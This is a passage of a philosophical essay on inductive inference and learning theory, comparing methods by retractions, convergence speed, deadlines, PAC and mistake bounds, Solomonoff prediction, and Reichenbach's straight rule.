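Two successive tosses differ half the time, so the coin-tossing reasoner retracts about N/2 times. If N is 10²⁰, it makes about 5 × 10¹⁹ retractions, while the bold method makes at most one, so the standard clearly excludes the coin-tossing reasoner.

The verdict is much less decisive for a reasoner that tosses the coin once and keeps the result until stage N, as the original guessing reasoner did. This reasoner needs one more retraction than the bold method, at stage N, if the coin lands on the denial of "all ravens are black", and no more than the bold method otherwise. On average it therefore needs half a retraction more, both when all ravens are black and when the first white raven comes after N. By the theorem, the reasoner is still beaten. But the difference is half a retraction whether N is ten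 or 10²⁰, so counting retractions does not measure how long the guessing lasts.

Counting retractions does not exclude the silent reasoner. Both of the theorem's rules permit "no opinion", and the silent reasoner never drops an answer before a white raven refutes it. If we compared methods world by world, a longer silence would even look better. A reasoner that stays silent for one more stage makes one fewer retraction in worlds where the first white raven comes just after the shorter silence ends, and does equally well in all other worlds.

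Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, illustrates the consequence with an example from artificial intelligence. Researchers believe that some computer program can match human intelligence, and they have tried n programs without success. If they try one more before giving up the belief, it might succeed, and they would avoid a retraction. The same argument applies after every failure, so if they always follow it and no such program exists, they will never find out. Schulte concludes that comparing retractions world by world is too strict for any question that requires induction. He instead compares methods by their worst-case number of retractions, which removes the reason to wait forever but still allows the ornithologist to wait until stage 10²⁰.

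The stubborn reasoner also passes if we count only retractions, since it retracts at most once, like the bold method. The theorem's second assumption excludes it because it repeats an answer that the data have refuted. But that assumption restricts which methods we compare, and counting retractions gives us no reason to impose it.

### When a retraction comes

Mayo-Wilson and Kelly therefore prove a second theorem, which compares when methods retract as well as how often. It drops the assumptions that a method never gives a refuted answer and that each theory fits only one set of effects. A convergent method is efficient from a given stage onwards if and only if it follows Ockham's razor and is stalwart from that stage onwards.

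The two methods have to be compared again after a white raven appears. Before any ravens have appeared, the worst cases of the bold and stubborn methods look alike, because a white raven may come arbitrarily late, and the bold method may therefore retract arbitrarily late too. But suppose that the hundredth raven is white. In every world that is still possible, the bold method then retracts at stage 100 and the stubborn method retracts later, at stage N, so the stubborn method does worse because of its delay.

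Mayo-Wilson and Kelly argue that it is better to retract early than late, although economists usually discount later losses, which would favor putting retractions off. They hold that if true information could force someone to give up a belief, the belief is not knowledge, even if it happens to be true. A method with more retractions still to come is therefore further from knowledge, and it gets closer by making them sooner. This argument depends on a contested account of knowledge, but we can fault the stubborn reasoner without it, because keeping the old answer after the white raven has appeared can only prolong an error.

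The silent reasoner still passes. It has nothing to retract before stage N, and if it later answers "all ravens are black" and sees a white raven, it retracts at once. Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel (2018) help to explain this in *Learning from Informants*, which studies algorithms that try to identify a set of numbers from examples labelled "in" or "out". They call a standard "delayable" if a learner can give its hypotheses late and still meet it. One such standard lets a learner change its hypothesis only when the data contradict it. A late learner can obey this rule because, once the data contradict a hypothesis, further data cannot remove the contradiction.

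Of the standards that Aschenbach and colleagues examine, only consistency with the data is not delayable, since a late hypothesis may conflict with data that have arrived in the meantime. This suggests that we could exclude the stubborn reasoner more simply by forbidding any answer that its data refute. But Aschenbach and colleagues also find that requiring consistency makes learning harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a stronger result by Kelly and Schulte, that for some hypotheses the requirement prevents even certain inquirers with more than computable powers from succeeding. An inquirer who is not logically omniscient may need more time or data to notice that a complex theory conflicts with the evidence, like the detective who had the railway timetable for a week before seeing what it implied. A standard for such reasoners has to let them discover a refutation before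 requiring a retraction.

Because of that allowance, the stalling reasoner can look efficient. Suppose we apply the standard to Pollock's reasoners by treating each newly built argument as a new observation. The stalling reasoner derives trivial theorems for 10²⁰ steps before it considers Herbert's statement, but it then retracts as soon as it builds the relevant argument. This looks efficient because the theory compares methods that receive the same data in the same order, whereas the stalling reasoner chooses which arguments to build next.

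### Adding speed

To exclude the silent reasoner, we need to value reaching the truth soon. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, treats convergence, fast convergence and steady convergence as three separate aims. He calls a convergent method "data-minimal" if no other convergent method would reach the truth at least as soon in every world and sooner in some.

Schulte proves that a convergent method is data-minimal exactly when, at every stage, there is some possible continuation of the data on which its current answer is true and the method never retracts it. The silent reasoner fails this test because it has no current answer. The stubborn reasoner fails it after seeing a white raven, because it is certain to abandon "all ravens are black" at stage N.

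The contrary method can meet the speed requirement because, while it answers "some raven is not black", the next raven could be white, and the method would then have been right from the start. Speed alone therefore does not rule out an arbitrary denial, but minimizing retractions does. Schulte applies both requirements to a problem with the same structure. A physicist wants to know whether a certain particle exists, and assumes that experiments will eventually detect it if it does. The only convergent method that is data-minimal and keeps the maximum number of retractions as low as possible denies that the particle exists until an experiment detects it. This corresponds to the bold method in the raven problem.

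Some questions have no method that achieves both aims. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Suppose we know t, and we know that all emeralds are green or all are grue. An inquirer who waits until t can answer without ever retracting. A data-minimal inquirer must guess before t, and the emerald examined at t may prove the guess wrong. Schulte says that inquirers then have to strike a subjective balance between speed and stability. Waiting until t reduces retractions in the worst case, which gives a reasoner an excuse for staying silent about the emeralds, but silence about the ravens brings no comparable gain.

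### Questions that allow no bound

Some limit-decidable questions allow no bound on retractions. Suppose an observer knows that all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and wants to know which. No finite set of sightings rules out either answer, because the swans seen so far could all be exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a method that converges to the right answer by starting with either one and switching whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other color. But the observer could see white swans until a convergent method answers "white", then black swans until it answers "black", and so on for any finite number of rounds before one color prevails. Every convergent method therefore has an infinite worst case, so, as Schulte acknowledges, comparing worst cases can't show that one is better than another.

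The efficiency theorem handles some of these questions by comparing methods one level at a time. For laws of unlimited degree, the overall worst case is also infinite, but each particular degree allows only a finite number of retractions. Computer scientists similarly compare running times for inputs of the same length. The theorem does not cover the swans, since it requires every possible set of effects to be finite, but comparing level by level still helps. If there are exactly k black swans, the 70% method can switch to "black" at most k times, because each switch requires a new black swan. It can switch to "white" at most k + 1 times, so it makes at most 2k + 1 retractions.

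Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, uses bounds of this kind for inquirers who can change their minds only a fixed number of times, a number he calls their "switching tolerance". In his example, Alice must keep enough collateral in an account, and Bob watches it. Bob cannot decide, even in the limit, whether the account will always hold enough from some point on. But for each k, he can decide the stronger claim that it will fall short at most k times and will always hold enough from some point on. He needs a tolerance of 2k + 1, since each shortfall and each recovery may change his mind and one further shortfall refutes the claim.

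With a tolerance of 5, Bob can investigate the claim for k = 2. If the account falls short once and then recovers for good, he reaches a stable true belief in that claim, which entails what he wanted to know. If it falls short three times before recovering for good, he ends up rejecting the stronger claim and gets no answer to his original question, so the bound makes him miss some truths.

It is less clear how to group the questions that Pollock's reasoners face, since no fixed number of retractions is enough for them. Grouping them by the length of their longest chain of defeaters would not be enough. In the example of the witness with infinitely many complaints and replies, the chains have only three arguments, yet a reasoner that considers each complaint before its reply retracts infinitely often. The grouping would also have to take into account the order in which the arguments arrive.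 Without a grouping of this kind, the instruction to minimise retractions gives these reasoners no guidance.

### How the question is framed

The number of retractions a method may need does not depend on the words we use. Describing emeralds as "grue" and "bleen" (the reverse of grue) makes "all emeralds are green" the more complicated description, but the theorem measures complexity by which observations are compatible with which theories, and translation does not change that. Suppose all emeralds may be green, or may be grue for any time t. In either vocabulary, a method that begins with "green" retracts at most once, while one that begins with "grue" for some t may have to retract twice.

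The count depends on which possibilities we consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in some versions of the puzzle, learning theory recommends "grue" to someone who has seen only green emeralds. To construct one such version, suppose the first nine emeralds are green and there are three kinds of possibility: all emeralds are green; all from the tenth onwards are blue; or they are blue from the tenth for some unknown time and then green forever.

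An inquirer who starts with the second possibility retracts at most once. A green tenth emerald would prove that all emeralds are green, and a later return to green after blue would prove the third possibility. An inquirer who starts with "all emeralds are green" may have to retract twice, first when the tenth emerald turns out blue and again when green emeralds return.

Learning theorists accept that the right method depends on the inquirer's aims and on which possibilities are open, and they do not claim to provide rules of induction for all occasions. That position is fair if something else determines the possibilities. But it also lets an inquirer justify a strange first guess by adopting strange background assumptions, and we cannot detect those assumptions by counting retractions.

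Dropping an ordinary assumption can also leave no methods for the standard to compare. Lin's *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (2022) considers a "hard" raven problem in which a white raven may stay hidden forever. A world with only black ravens and a world with one hidden white raven then produce the same observations but have different correct answers, so no method can converge to the truth in both.

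Lin responds by distinguishing stricter and weaker standards of convergence. The strictest that he discusses, "uniform convergence", requires a single number of observations after which the method is right in every possible world. No method can meet it even in the ordinary raven problem, because the first white raven may appear arbitrarily late. "Identification in the limit" allows that number to differ between worlds, so the bold method meets it in the ordinary problem, but no method meets it in the hard one. Lin holds that a best method must meet such a standard whenever some method can. For the hard problem, he therefore looks for weaker standards that can be met but are still strong enough to favour "all ravens are black" over both its denial and permanent silence. Pollock's limit criterion would also have to be weakened for the birdwatcher's endless letters, since no reasoner of his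 type can satisfy it there.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Occam's Razor*, finds some of the ways Kelly and his collaborators define "complexity" and "faster" in the theorem less than compelling, though he expects these problems to be solvable. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly themselves call their definition of simplicity very narrow, because it cannot represent knowledge about the order in which effects appear. For example, if one effect always follows immediately after another, we should count the two as one, which changes the number of retractions that the data can force.

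### Retractions and errors

A method that retracts less may be wrong for longer. If the first white raven appears at stage 10²⁰, the bold method retracts only once but gives a false answer at every earlier stage. The contrary method would be right throughout if the white raven appeared before the method changed its answer. The silent reasoner makes no errors before stage N because it gives no answers until then.

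Mayo-Wilson and Kelly reply that errors cannot replace retractions as the basis of comparison. In the simplest worlds, a method that follows Ockham's razor never errs, while one that breaks it errs at least once in some of them. In more complex worlds, every convergent method can make any number of errors, because it can hold a false theory for arbitrarily long before the data refute it. Schulte similarly proves that a convergent method's errors can be limited to a fixed number only if the evidence is certain to settle the question conclusively eventually. Adding errors to the list of things to minimise therefore does not change the efficiency theorem's recommendations.

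This reply shows that worst-case totals of errors are too coarse to rank the methods, but it does not show that the errors are unimportant. An ornithologist who learned that her method had the best record for avoiding retractions would still not know how likely its present answer was to be true. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, argues on these grounds that Kelly's justification does not warrant confidence in the recommended theories' claims about the world. He considers this a serious problem if even our best-tested theories depend on appeals to simplicity.

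The defence is that the razor gives a reason to choose a method, not evidence that a simple theory is probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Kelly's comparison between a straight highway and a winding back road that lead to the same town. Recommending the highway doesn't imply that the traveller has already arrived. The comparison answers the charge that the theorem fails at its intended purpose. But the bold method's answer at stage 99 is a belief about ravens as well as a step in an inquiry. The theorem gives the ornithologist a reason to choose the method that produced this belief, but it doesn't establish how confident she should be that all ravens are black.

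## The view that a guarantee needs a deadline or an error bound

An ornithologist who follows the bold method about ravens knows that she will retract at most once, but not when. She learns even less from the limit criterion. Many learning theorists therefore want a guarantee to include either a deadline by which the reasoner's verdict will be right or a bound on its total error. On this view, a guarantee with neither is of little use to a finite reasoner, because the guessing reasoner can meet the same guarantee. But for the questions that led Pollock to the limit criterion, no reasoner can meet this demand in its simplest form.

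### No computable deadline

Let R be any reasoner that a machine can run and that satisfies the limit criterion for some fixed inputs. Suppose we also had a computable deadline for R, meaning an algorithm that takes a proposition P and returns a number d(P) such that R's verdict on P has settled by stage d(P). We could then find out whether P is warranted:

1. Compute d(P).
2. Run R until stage d(P).
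3. Read R's verdict on P.

This verdict is final, and R's final verdicts are correct by the limit criterion, so the procedure would decide which propositions are warranted. Church's theorem rules out any such procedure for the guidebook, so no reasoner that handles the guidebook correctly has a computable deadline. Setting d(P) far later than the true settling time would not help, because the procedure would work just as well.

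In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) calls a stage after which the answers stay fixed a "modulus of convergence". In *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models*, Goldfarb (2025) defines a substitute that a machine can compute. This "seeming" modulus is a stage since which no answer has changed so far, and it keeps that status forever if and only if it is a real modulus. So the toy reasoner can report at stage 1,000,000 that its verdict on the barber has stood since stage 0, but it may later have to withdraw both the report and the verdict.

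A limit on retractions doesn't supply a deadline either. Putnam thinks it "obviously better" to know that a machine will change its answer at most k times. The toy reasoner changes each answer at most once, but by the proof above, it has no computable deadline.

No algorithm can compute a limit on the number of stages at which R is wrong about P either, though this asks for less than a date. Suppose an algorithm could compute such a limit, e(P). We could run R for 2e(P) + 1 stages and take the verdict it gave most often. At most e(P) of those verdicts would be wrong, so the majority would always be right, and we would again have an impossible decision procedure.

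It follows that for any computable function f, R is wrong about infinitely many propositions P for more than f(P) stages. If there were only finitely many, we could put their right answers in a table and use f for the rest. In particular, whatever N the guessing reasoner uses, a good reasoner is wrong about infinitely many questions for more than N stages, so delay alone is not a sign of bad reasoning.

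The proof allows a deadline that depends on the argument that settles a question. For example, a reasoner could be required to reject an impossible guidebook entry once the list of strings reaches the entry's first disproof. If that disproof has L symbols and the alphabet has 100, the toy reasoner will find it within 1.02 × 100ᴸ strings. But for a disproof of only ten symbols, this deadline allows slightly more than 10²⁰ stages, so a reasoner that guesses until stage 10²⁰ could still meet it. A better search for proofs would justify a stricter deadline. Even then, nobody could use the deadline to certify a verdict in advance without ruling out longer disproofs.

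### How late a correct verdict can come

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function, which shows how long these delays can be. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it does next. Among the machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape of zeros, some run forever and the others eventually halt. For each n, the busy beaver function gives the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

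Suppose a reasoner works like the toy reasoner and presumes that each machine will run forever until it sees the machine halt. For the halting machine that runs longest, it is wrong for as many steps as the busy beaver function gives. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) lists the values for small machines:

| States | Longest run of a machine that halts | Time at a billion steps a second |
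|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 steps | 6 billionths of a second |
| 3 | 21 steps | 21 billionths of a second |
| 4 | 107 steps | 107 billionths of a second |
| 5 | 47,176,870 steps | About a twentieth of a second |
| 6 | More than 2↑↑↑5 steps | Vastly more than 3,170 years |

The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. The number of twos in it is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The guessing reasoner's 10²⁰ stages are negligible by comparison. Yet a six-state machine has only twelve instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol.

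*Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) gives a short proof that no algorithm computes the busy beaver function. If one did, we could run any n-state machine for one step more than the function's value at n, and a machine that had not halted by then never would. This is the argument against computable deadlines, applied to halting. Radó also proved that every computable function eventually falls below the busy beaver function and, as *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) explains, stays below it. So for any computable deadline and every sufficiently large n, some n-state machine halts after the deadline.

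If we consider only machines of one size, there is a deadline, because there are finitely many of them. For five states, it is 47,176,870 steps. But the deadline may be very hard to find. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered the machine that takes this many steps, but nobody proved until the 2020s that no halting five-state machine runs longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the value for 20 states. If he is right, those machines have a correct deadline, but nobody can prove what it is from these axioms.

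### A deadline for being nearly right

These results concern exact answers to every question. Some problems have computable deadlines if we accept answers that are probably nearly right. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed this idea in 1984, in a theory now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

Suppose an ornithologist knows that a certain owl breeds in every wood above some critical size and in no smaller wood. She has 1,024 candidates for the critical size, and one of them is right. She visits woods at random, checks each for owls, and adopts any candidate that fits everything she has seen. She wants to be 99% sure of ending up with a candidate that is wrong about at most 5% of woods. If H is the number of hypotheses, ε the error she tolerates and δ the chance of failure she tolerates, it is enough to visit m woods, where

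m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

Here that is 20 × (6.93 + 4.61), or about 230.7, so 231 woods are enough.

A candidate that is wrong about more than 5% of woods fits a randomly chosen wood with a probability below 0.95. The probability that it fits all 231 woods visited is therefore below 0.95²³¹, which is less than one in 100,000. At most 1,024 candidates are this bad, so the probability that any of them fits all 231 is below 1%.

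This standard excludes the guessing reasoner. If it is still tossing a coin for each wood after 231 visits, it gets about half of them wrong. Unlike a count of retractions, the standard also excludes the silent reasoner. A reasoner may still guess during the first 230 visits, but we can calculate in advance when the guessing must stop.

The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses fits perfectly. If none does, the usual formula requires about 2,450 woods just to estimate every candidate's error rate to within five percentage points. The ornithologist must also choose her woods independently, and from the same population as the woods she will later judge. If she learns only from woods near roads, observing 231 of them does not guarantee her accuracy in remote ones. The formula gives the number of observations needed but not the time it takes to find a hypothesis that fits them, so Valiant's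 own definition also limited the learner's computing time.

Asking for a deadline may also change the question from whether all ravens are black to whether nearly all are. If at least 5% of ravens were not black, the chance that 90 randomly chosen ravens would all be black would be below 1%. So 90 black ravens are good evidence that nearly all ravens are black. But however many black ravens we see, we cannot set a date by which we will know that all are black, because any sample may miss a single white raven in a large population.

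Random sampling does not give the guidebook a computable deadline either. Suppose a tourist picks entry k with probability 1/2ᵏ. By some stage, the toy reasoner is right about the tourist's entry with a probability of 95%, and by some stage with a probability of 99%. But no algorithm can compute such a stage for every tolerance. If one could, we could decide entry k by computing a stage at which the chance of error is below 1/2ᵏ and reading the reasoner's verdict on entry k at that stage. The verdict would have to be right, because a wrong verdict on entry k would by itself make the chance of error at least 1/2ᵏ. The ornithologist can calculate her deadline because she can check any wood for owls, whereas nobody has a general way to check that an entry contains no contradiction.

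### A limit on the number of mistakes

Suppose the ornithologist can no longer choose woods at random. Someone else picks them, perhaps to mislead her, and she must predict whether each wood has owls before she goes in. She can use a method called the halving algorithm:

1. Let every candidate that fits the woods visited so far vote on the next wood.
2. Predict whatever the majority predicts.
3. Visit the wood and discard every candidate that was wrong.

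Whenever she makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, so she discards them. Ten mistakes are therefore enough to reduce 1,024 candidates to one. She never discards the right candidate, so it must be the one left, and she makes at most ten mistakes, whatever the order of the woods.

This argument does not determine when the mistakes happen. If the next million woods are all larger than every remaining candidate for the critical size, the candidates agree about all of them, and she makes no mistakes but also learns nothing. Her tenth mistake could come at the 10²⁰th wood, and she might hold a wrong view of the critical size until then despite having made only nine wrong predictions. Her result does not conflict with Schulte's proof that no convergent method can limit its errors unless the evidence is sure to settle the question, because Schulte counts the stages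 at which an inquirer holds a false theory, while the ornithologist's bound covers only her predictions about the next wood.

A bound of ten mistakes also excludes the guessing reasoner, which makes about 500 in the first 1,000 woods. But we have to specify the number. If we required only a finite total, a reasoner that guessed for N woods and then used the halving algorithm would pass, however large N was, because it makes at most N + 10 mistakes.

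This guarantee holds however the woods are chosen, but it assumes that one of the 1,024 candidates is right and that the ornithologist learns the truth after every prediction. Pollock's reasoner usually gets no such feedback, for example about the harmless entries in the guidebook.

### Prediction with every program at once

In 1964, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that resembles the halving algorithm but uses every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The observations form a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the task is to predict the next one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains how the method weighs the programs. We choose a universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program, and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Short programs therefore count for more. If λ(x) is the total weight of the programs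 whose output begins with the data x, the predicted probability that the next observation is 1 is

λ(x1) / λ(x)

where x1 is the data followed by a 1. The total weight λ(x) is roughly the probability that the machine would produce x if we fed it random bits.

The proof of the halving algorithm's bound also works here. Suppose a program of K bits generates the true sequence. Its weight, 2^(−K), is never removed. The total weight starts at 1 or less and falls by at least half whenever the method assigns the wrong bit the higher probability. After K + 1 such mistakes, the total would be less than 2^(−K), which is impossible because the true program's weight alone is that large. The method therefore makes at most K mistakes. With 1,024 programs of ten bits each, this gives the ornithologist's limit of ten.

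The true process may also involve chance, like a biased coin. We then measure the error at each step by squaring the difference between the predicted and the true probability. Solomonoff proved that the expected total of these squared errors, over an endless sequence, is finite. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states the limit in terms of the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution, which is the length K of the shortest program that computes it. For sequences of 0s and 1s,

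expected total squared error ≤ ½ K ln 2

or about 0.35K. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence.

A finite total means that the errors eventually become small, but it doesn't determine when. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* improves the bound by relating future errors to the complexity of the true process given the data so far, but this doesn't yield a computable deadline. On an endless run of 0s, Solomonoff's method makes finitely many mistakes, so from some point on it always predicts another 0. Suppose instead that the true program prints 0s while it simulates a Turing machine and prints 1s after that machine halts. If the machine halts late enough, the method will predict a 0 when the first 1 arrives. Since halting times outgrow every computable function, no algorithm can calculate when the last mistake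 will occur from the length of the true program.

The error bound does exclude the guessing reasoner if we fix an ordinary machine. On such a machine, a very short program prints zeros forever. A reasoner that gives each bit a probability of one half adds a squared error of ¼ at every step on that sequence, for a total of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ by stage 10²⁰, which is far more than the bound allows.

But no finite reasoner can use Solomonoff's method, because, as Neth explains, its predictions are only computable in the limit. An algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right probability, but an estimate may move further away before it gets closer, and we have no computable deadline for reaching a given accuracy. So the problem that the error bound was supposed to solve comes up again for each prediction. We also can't switch to a computable method with an equally general guarantee. Neth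 sets out an argument for this that Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. A machine can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor, and the predictor never does better than chance on it. Therefore, no computable method has a finite limit on its mistakes for every computable sequence.

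### A universal machine that starts with coin tosses

The length of the shortest program also depends on which universal machine we choose. For any two universal machines, the shortest programs for the same output differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter. This result is called the invariance theorem. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant to the error bound. But we can choose a machine that makes this constant as large as we like, so the bound can again permit the guessing reasoner.

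Let U be an ordinary universal machine and m any number. We define a new machine, V, that reads the first m bits of its program. If they are all zeros, V runs the rest of the program on U. Otherwise, it copies the rest of the program to its output.

V is universal, since it can run any program for U with m zeros in front. But if we feed V random bits, the chance that the first m are all zeros is only 2^(−m). Otherwise V just copies the bits, so almost all the initial weight is on copied coin tosses. Each observation halves the weight of the copied strings that fit the data, but for the first m − 10 observations, the programs for U still have less than a thousandth of the surviving weight. So whatever the data, the method gives the next bit a probability within a thousandth of one half. If a program generates the data, then some time after m observations the programs for U have almost all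 the weight, and the method predicts almost as it would have with U.

If m is 10²⁰, Solomonoff's method on V is in effect a guessing reasoner. It treats the first 10²⁰ observations as coin tosses, even if they are all zeros, and then predicts well. This doesn't violate the error bound, because every program for U is 10²⁰ bits longer on V and the bound grows with program length.

Other machines can favour a particular wrong prediction. Neth describes "gruesome" machines, on which a sequence of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a sequence of zeros alone. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, we can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. It replies that the choice matters only for short sequences. But what counts as short depends on the machine, and for V a sequence of 10¹⁹ observations is short.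 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly notes that Solomonoff's method succeeds asymptotically even with terrible choices of machine. This is true, but we could say the same of the guessing reasoner. (For agents that choose their own actions, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a bad choice can do permanent harm.)

### Whether some machines are more natural

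Most people would agree that V is contrived, but we can't yet exclude it by requiring Solomonoff's method to use a natural machine, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls this the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest. It suggests listing properties that a good machine should have and showing that some machine has them all. It is hard to find properties that exclude machines like V without assuming that our own languages are best.

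A short definition is not enough. The definition of V takes only a few sentences even when m is 10²⁰, because 10²⁰ is a short way to write a large number.

A better argument compares how much each choice of machine could add to K. U can run V's programs through a short interpreter, which only has to count m bits, check them and then copy or run the rest. Choosing U rather than V therefore adds at most the length of this interpreter, perhaps a few hundred bits, to K for any sequence, while choosing V rather than U can add about 10²⁰ bits. So someone who doesn't know which machine suits the world better risks a much larger increase in K by choosing V, and this argument doesn't depend on U being familiar.

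However, the argument compares only two machines. Someone could define a third machine, W, with a built-in table of 10²⁰ arbitrary bits that gives short programs to sequences found in the table. U may then need an interpreter of about 10²⁰ bits to run W's programs. To dismiss W because its definition is so long, we would have to choose a language in which to measure that length, and the choice of language was the original problem. The comparison gives us good reason to prefer U to V, but it doesn't define the natural machine.

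In practice, we might consider only the programming languages people use. Interpreters between them are nowhere near 10²⁰ bits long, so none of these languages would reproduce the guessing reasoner's 3,170 years. But if an interpreter takes a million bits, the limit on mistakes may differ by a million between two reasonable languages. A limit that can vary this much doesn't help an ornithologist who will see a few thousand birds in her life. Appealing to natural machines therefore works much better against an enormous arbitrary start than against a moderate one.

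*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests another remedy, placing what we already know before the new data. If the ornithologist's sequence begins with all of existing science, it is already long, and the choice of machine should make little difference to her predictions about owls. This is sensible advice for someone who has inherited a science, but people had to acquire that science by reasoning from earlier observations, when they had less prior knowledge to include. And however much we know, we can define a version of V whose m is larger than the length of the whole record.

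An error bound can therefore exclude the guessing reasoner only after we have chosen a universal machine. Since a version of the bound holds for every such machine, we cannot use the bound to choose among them.

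## Can convergence alone choose between methods? The dispute over induction

Solomonoff's method eventually predicts well with any universal machine, so its long-run success gives us no reason to choose one machine over another. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s about a simpler version of this problem, in which several rules for estimating how often a coin lands heads would all eventually reach the right figure. They disagree about whether that gives us a reason to prefer one of the rules now.

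The argument began as a reply to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that nothing can justify inferring what we have not observed from what we have. Logic cannot justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the future will differ from the past. Past success cannot justify it either, because we would have to assume that past success tells us something about the future. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953) accepted both points, but replied in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* that Hume demanded too much. A doctor may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but if she knows that nothing else could, she has good reason to operate. Reichenbach tries to show that we have the same kind of reason to use induction.

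### If there is a limit, the rule finds it

Suppose a coin is tossed forever, and let fₙ be the proportion of heads in the first n tosses. This proportion has a limit p if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a toss after which fₙ stays within ε of p. Reichenbach holds that the aim of induction is to find such limits. A law without exceptions is the special case in which the limit is 1.

His rule of induction, now usually called the "straight rule", is to estimate p by fₙ. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it gives 0.6. Reichenbach defends it as follows:

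1. If the frequency has a limit, fₙ eventually stays as close to it as we like. The straight rule's estimate is fₙ, so the estimate does too.
2. If the frequency has no limit, no rule can find one.
3. The straight rule therefore finds the limit if any rule can.

The first step follows from the definition of a limit and assumes nothing about how orderly the world is. But like the limit criterion, it doesn't specify a time by which the estimate will be within a given margin and stay there.

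The argument has a gap if we want to predict single events as well as find limits. Briesen's recent defence of Reichenbach, *In Defence of Science*, points out that a soothsayer might correctly predict every toss of a coin even if its frequency of heads had no limit. Reichenbach answers that the soothsayer's record of success would then have a limit, which the straight rule would find. We could then discover that the soothsayer is reliable, but as Briesen says, Reichenbach does not explain how this justifies using the straight rule on the coin itself.

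The argument also assumes that trying has no downside. Reichenbach compares the user of his rule to a man who casts a net in an unexplored part of the sea, where there may be no fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports Marc Lange's objection that the advice to cast the net may be wrong if casting it is expensive. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid false beliefs may do better to make no estimate. Briesen thinks that Reichenbach can answer this only by pointing out that people have to make predictions to survive.

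### The rules that agree only in the end

Even if we repair these gaps, the argument supports many rules besides the straight rule. Reichenbach himself noticed that we can add a correction cₙ to the observed frequency and still find the limit, as long as the corrections shrink to zero. Every rule that finds the limit whenever one exists has this form. Its correction is the difference between its estimate and the observed frequency, which must shrink to zero because both approach the same limit.

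Suppose the correction is 0.3 until the billionth toss and zero from then on. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, this rule estimates the limiting frequency of heads as 0.9. At one toss a second, it adds 0.3 for almost 32 years. Its estimates still converge to the limit, because from the billionth toss on it is the same as the straight rule.

For any finite record of tosses and any number r from 0 to 1, we can just as easily define a rule that gives r for that record and follows the straight rule for all others. On any endless series of tosses, the two rules differ at most once, so the new rule converges to the limit whenever the straight rule does. The requirement to converge therefore places no restriction on what we may estimate after 1,000 tosses. This is the same proof as for the guessing reasoner, with estimates in place of verdicts.

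Requiring convergence does exclude some rules. Wesley Salmon (1925–2001), an American philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis under Reichenbach, contrasts the straight rule with two others. The "a priori" rule ignores the data and assigns every possible outcome the same frequency, while the "counterinductive" rule subtracts the observed frequency from 1. Neither generally finds the limit, but some rules that do find it give some of the same estimates.

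| Rule | Estimate after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses | Does it find the limit whenever there is one? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.6 | Yes |
| A priori | 0.5 | No |
| Counterinductive | 0.4 | No |
| Straight, plus 0.3 until the billionth toss | 0.9 | Yes |
| Counterinductive until the billionth toss, then straight | 0.4 | Yes |

Salmon considered Reichenbach's approach the most promising answer to Hume, but concluded that it justifies "too wide a variety of rules". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Laurence BonJour also objected that it barely addresses the short run, where people actually make inductive inferences.

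Salmon's *The Short Run* (1955) concerns a different gap between the long run and the present, which Peirce had noticed. In his example, someone can draw a single card from a pack with 25 red cards and one black, or from a pack with 25 black and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. Choosing the mostly black pack would be foolish, but a long-run frequency does not determine the result of one draw. So even a person who knew the limit was 0.6 would need a reason to rely on it for the next toss. The person who has seen 1,000 tosses is worse off, because they don't know the limit.

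### Simplicity, risk and practical limits

Reichenbach thought the choice among convergent rules mattered little, because they all lead to the same value if we continue long enough. He preferred the straight rule because it was simpler and, he said, carried the smallest risk.

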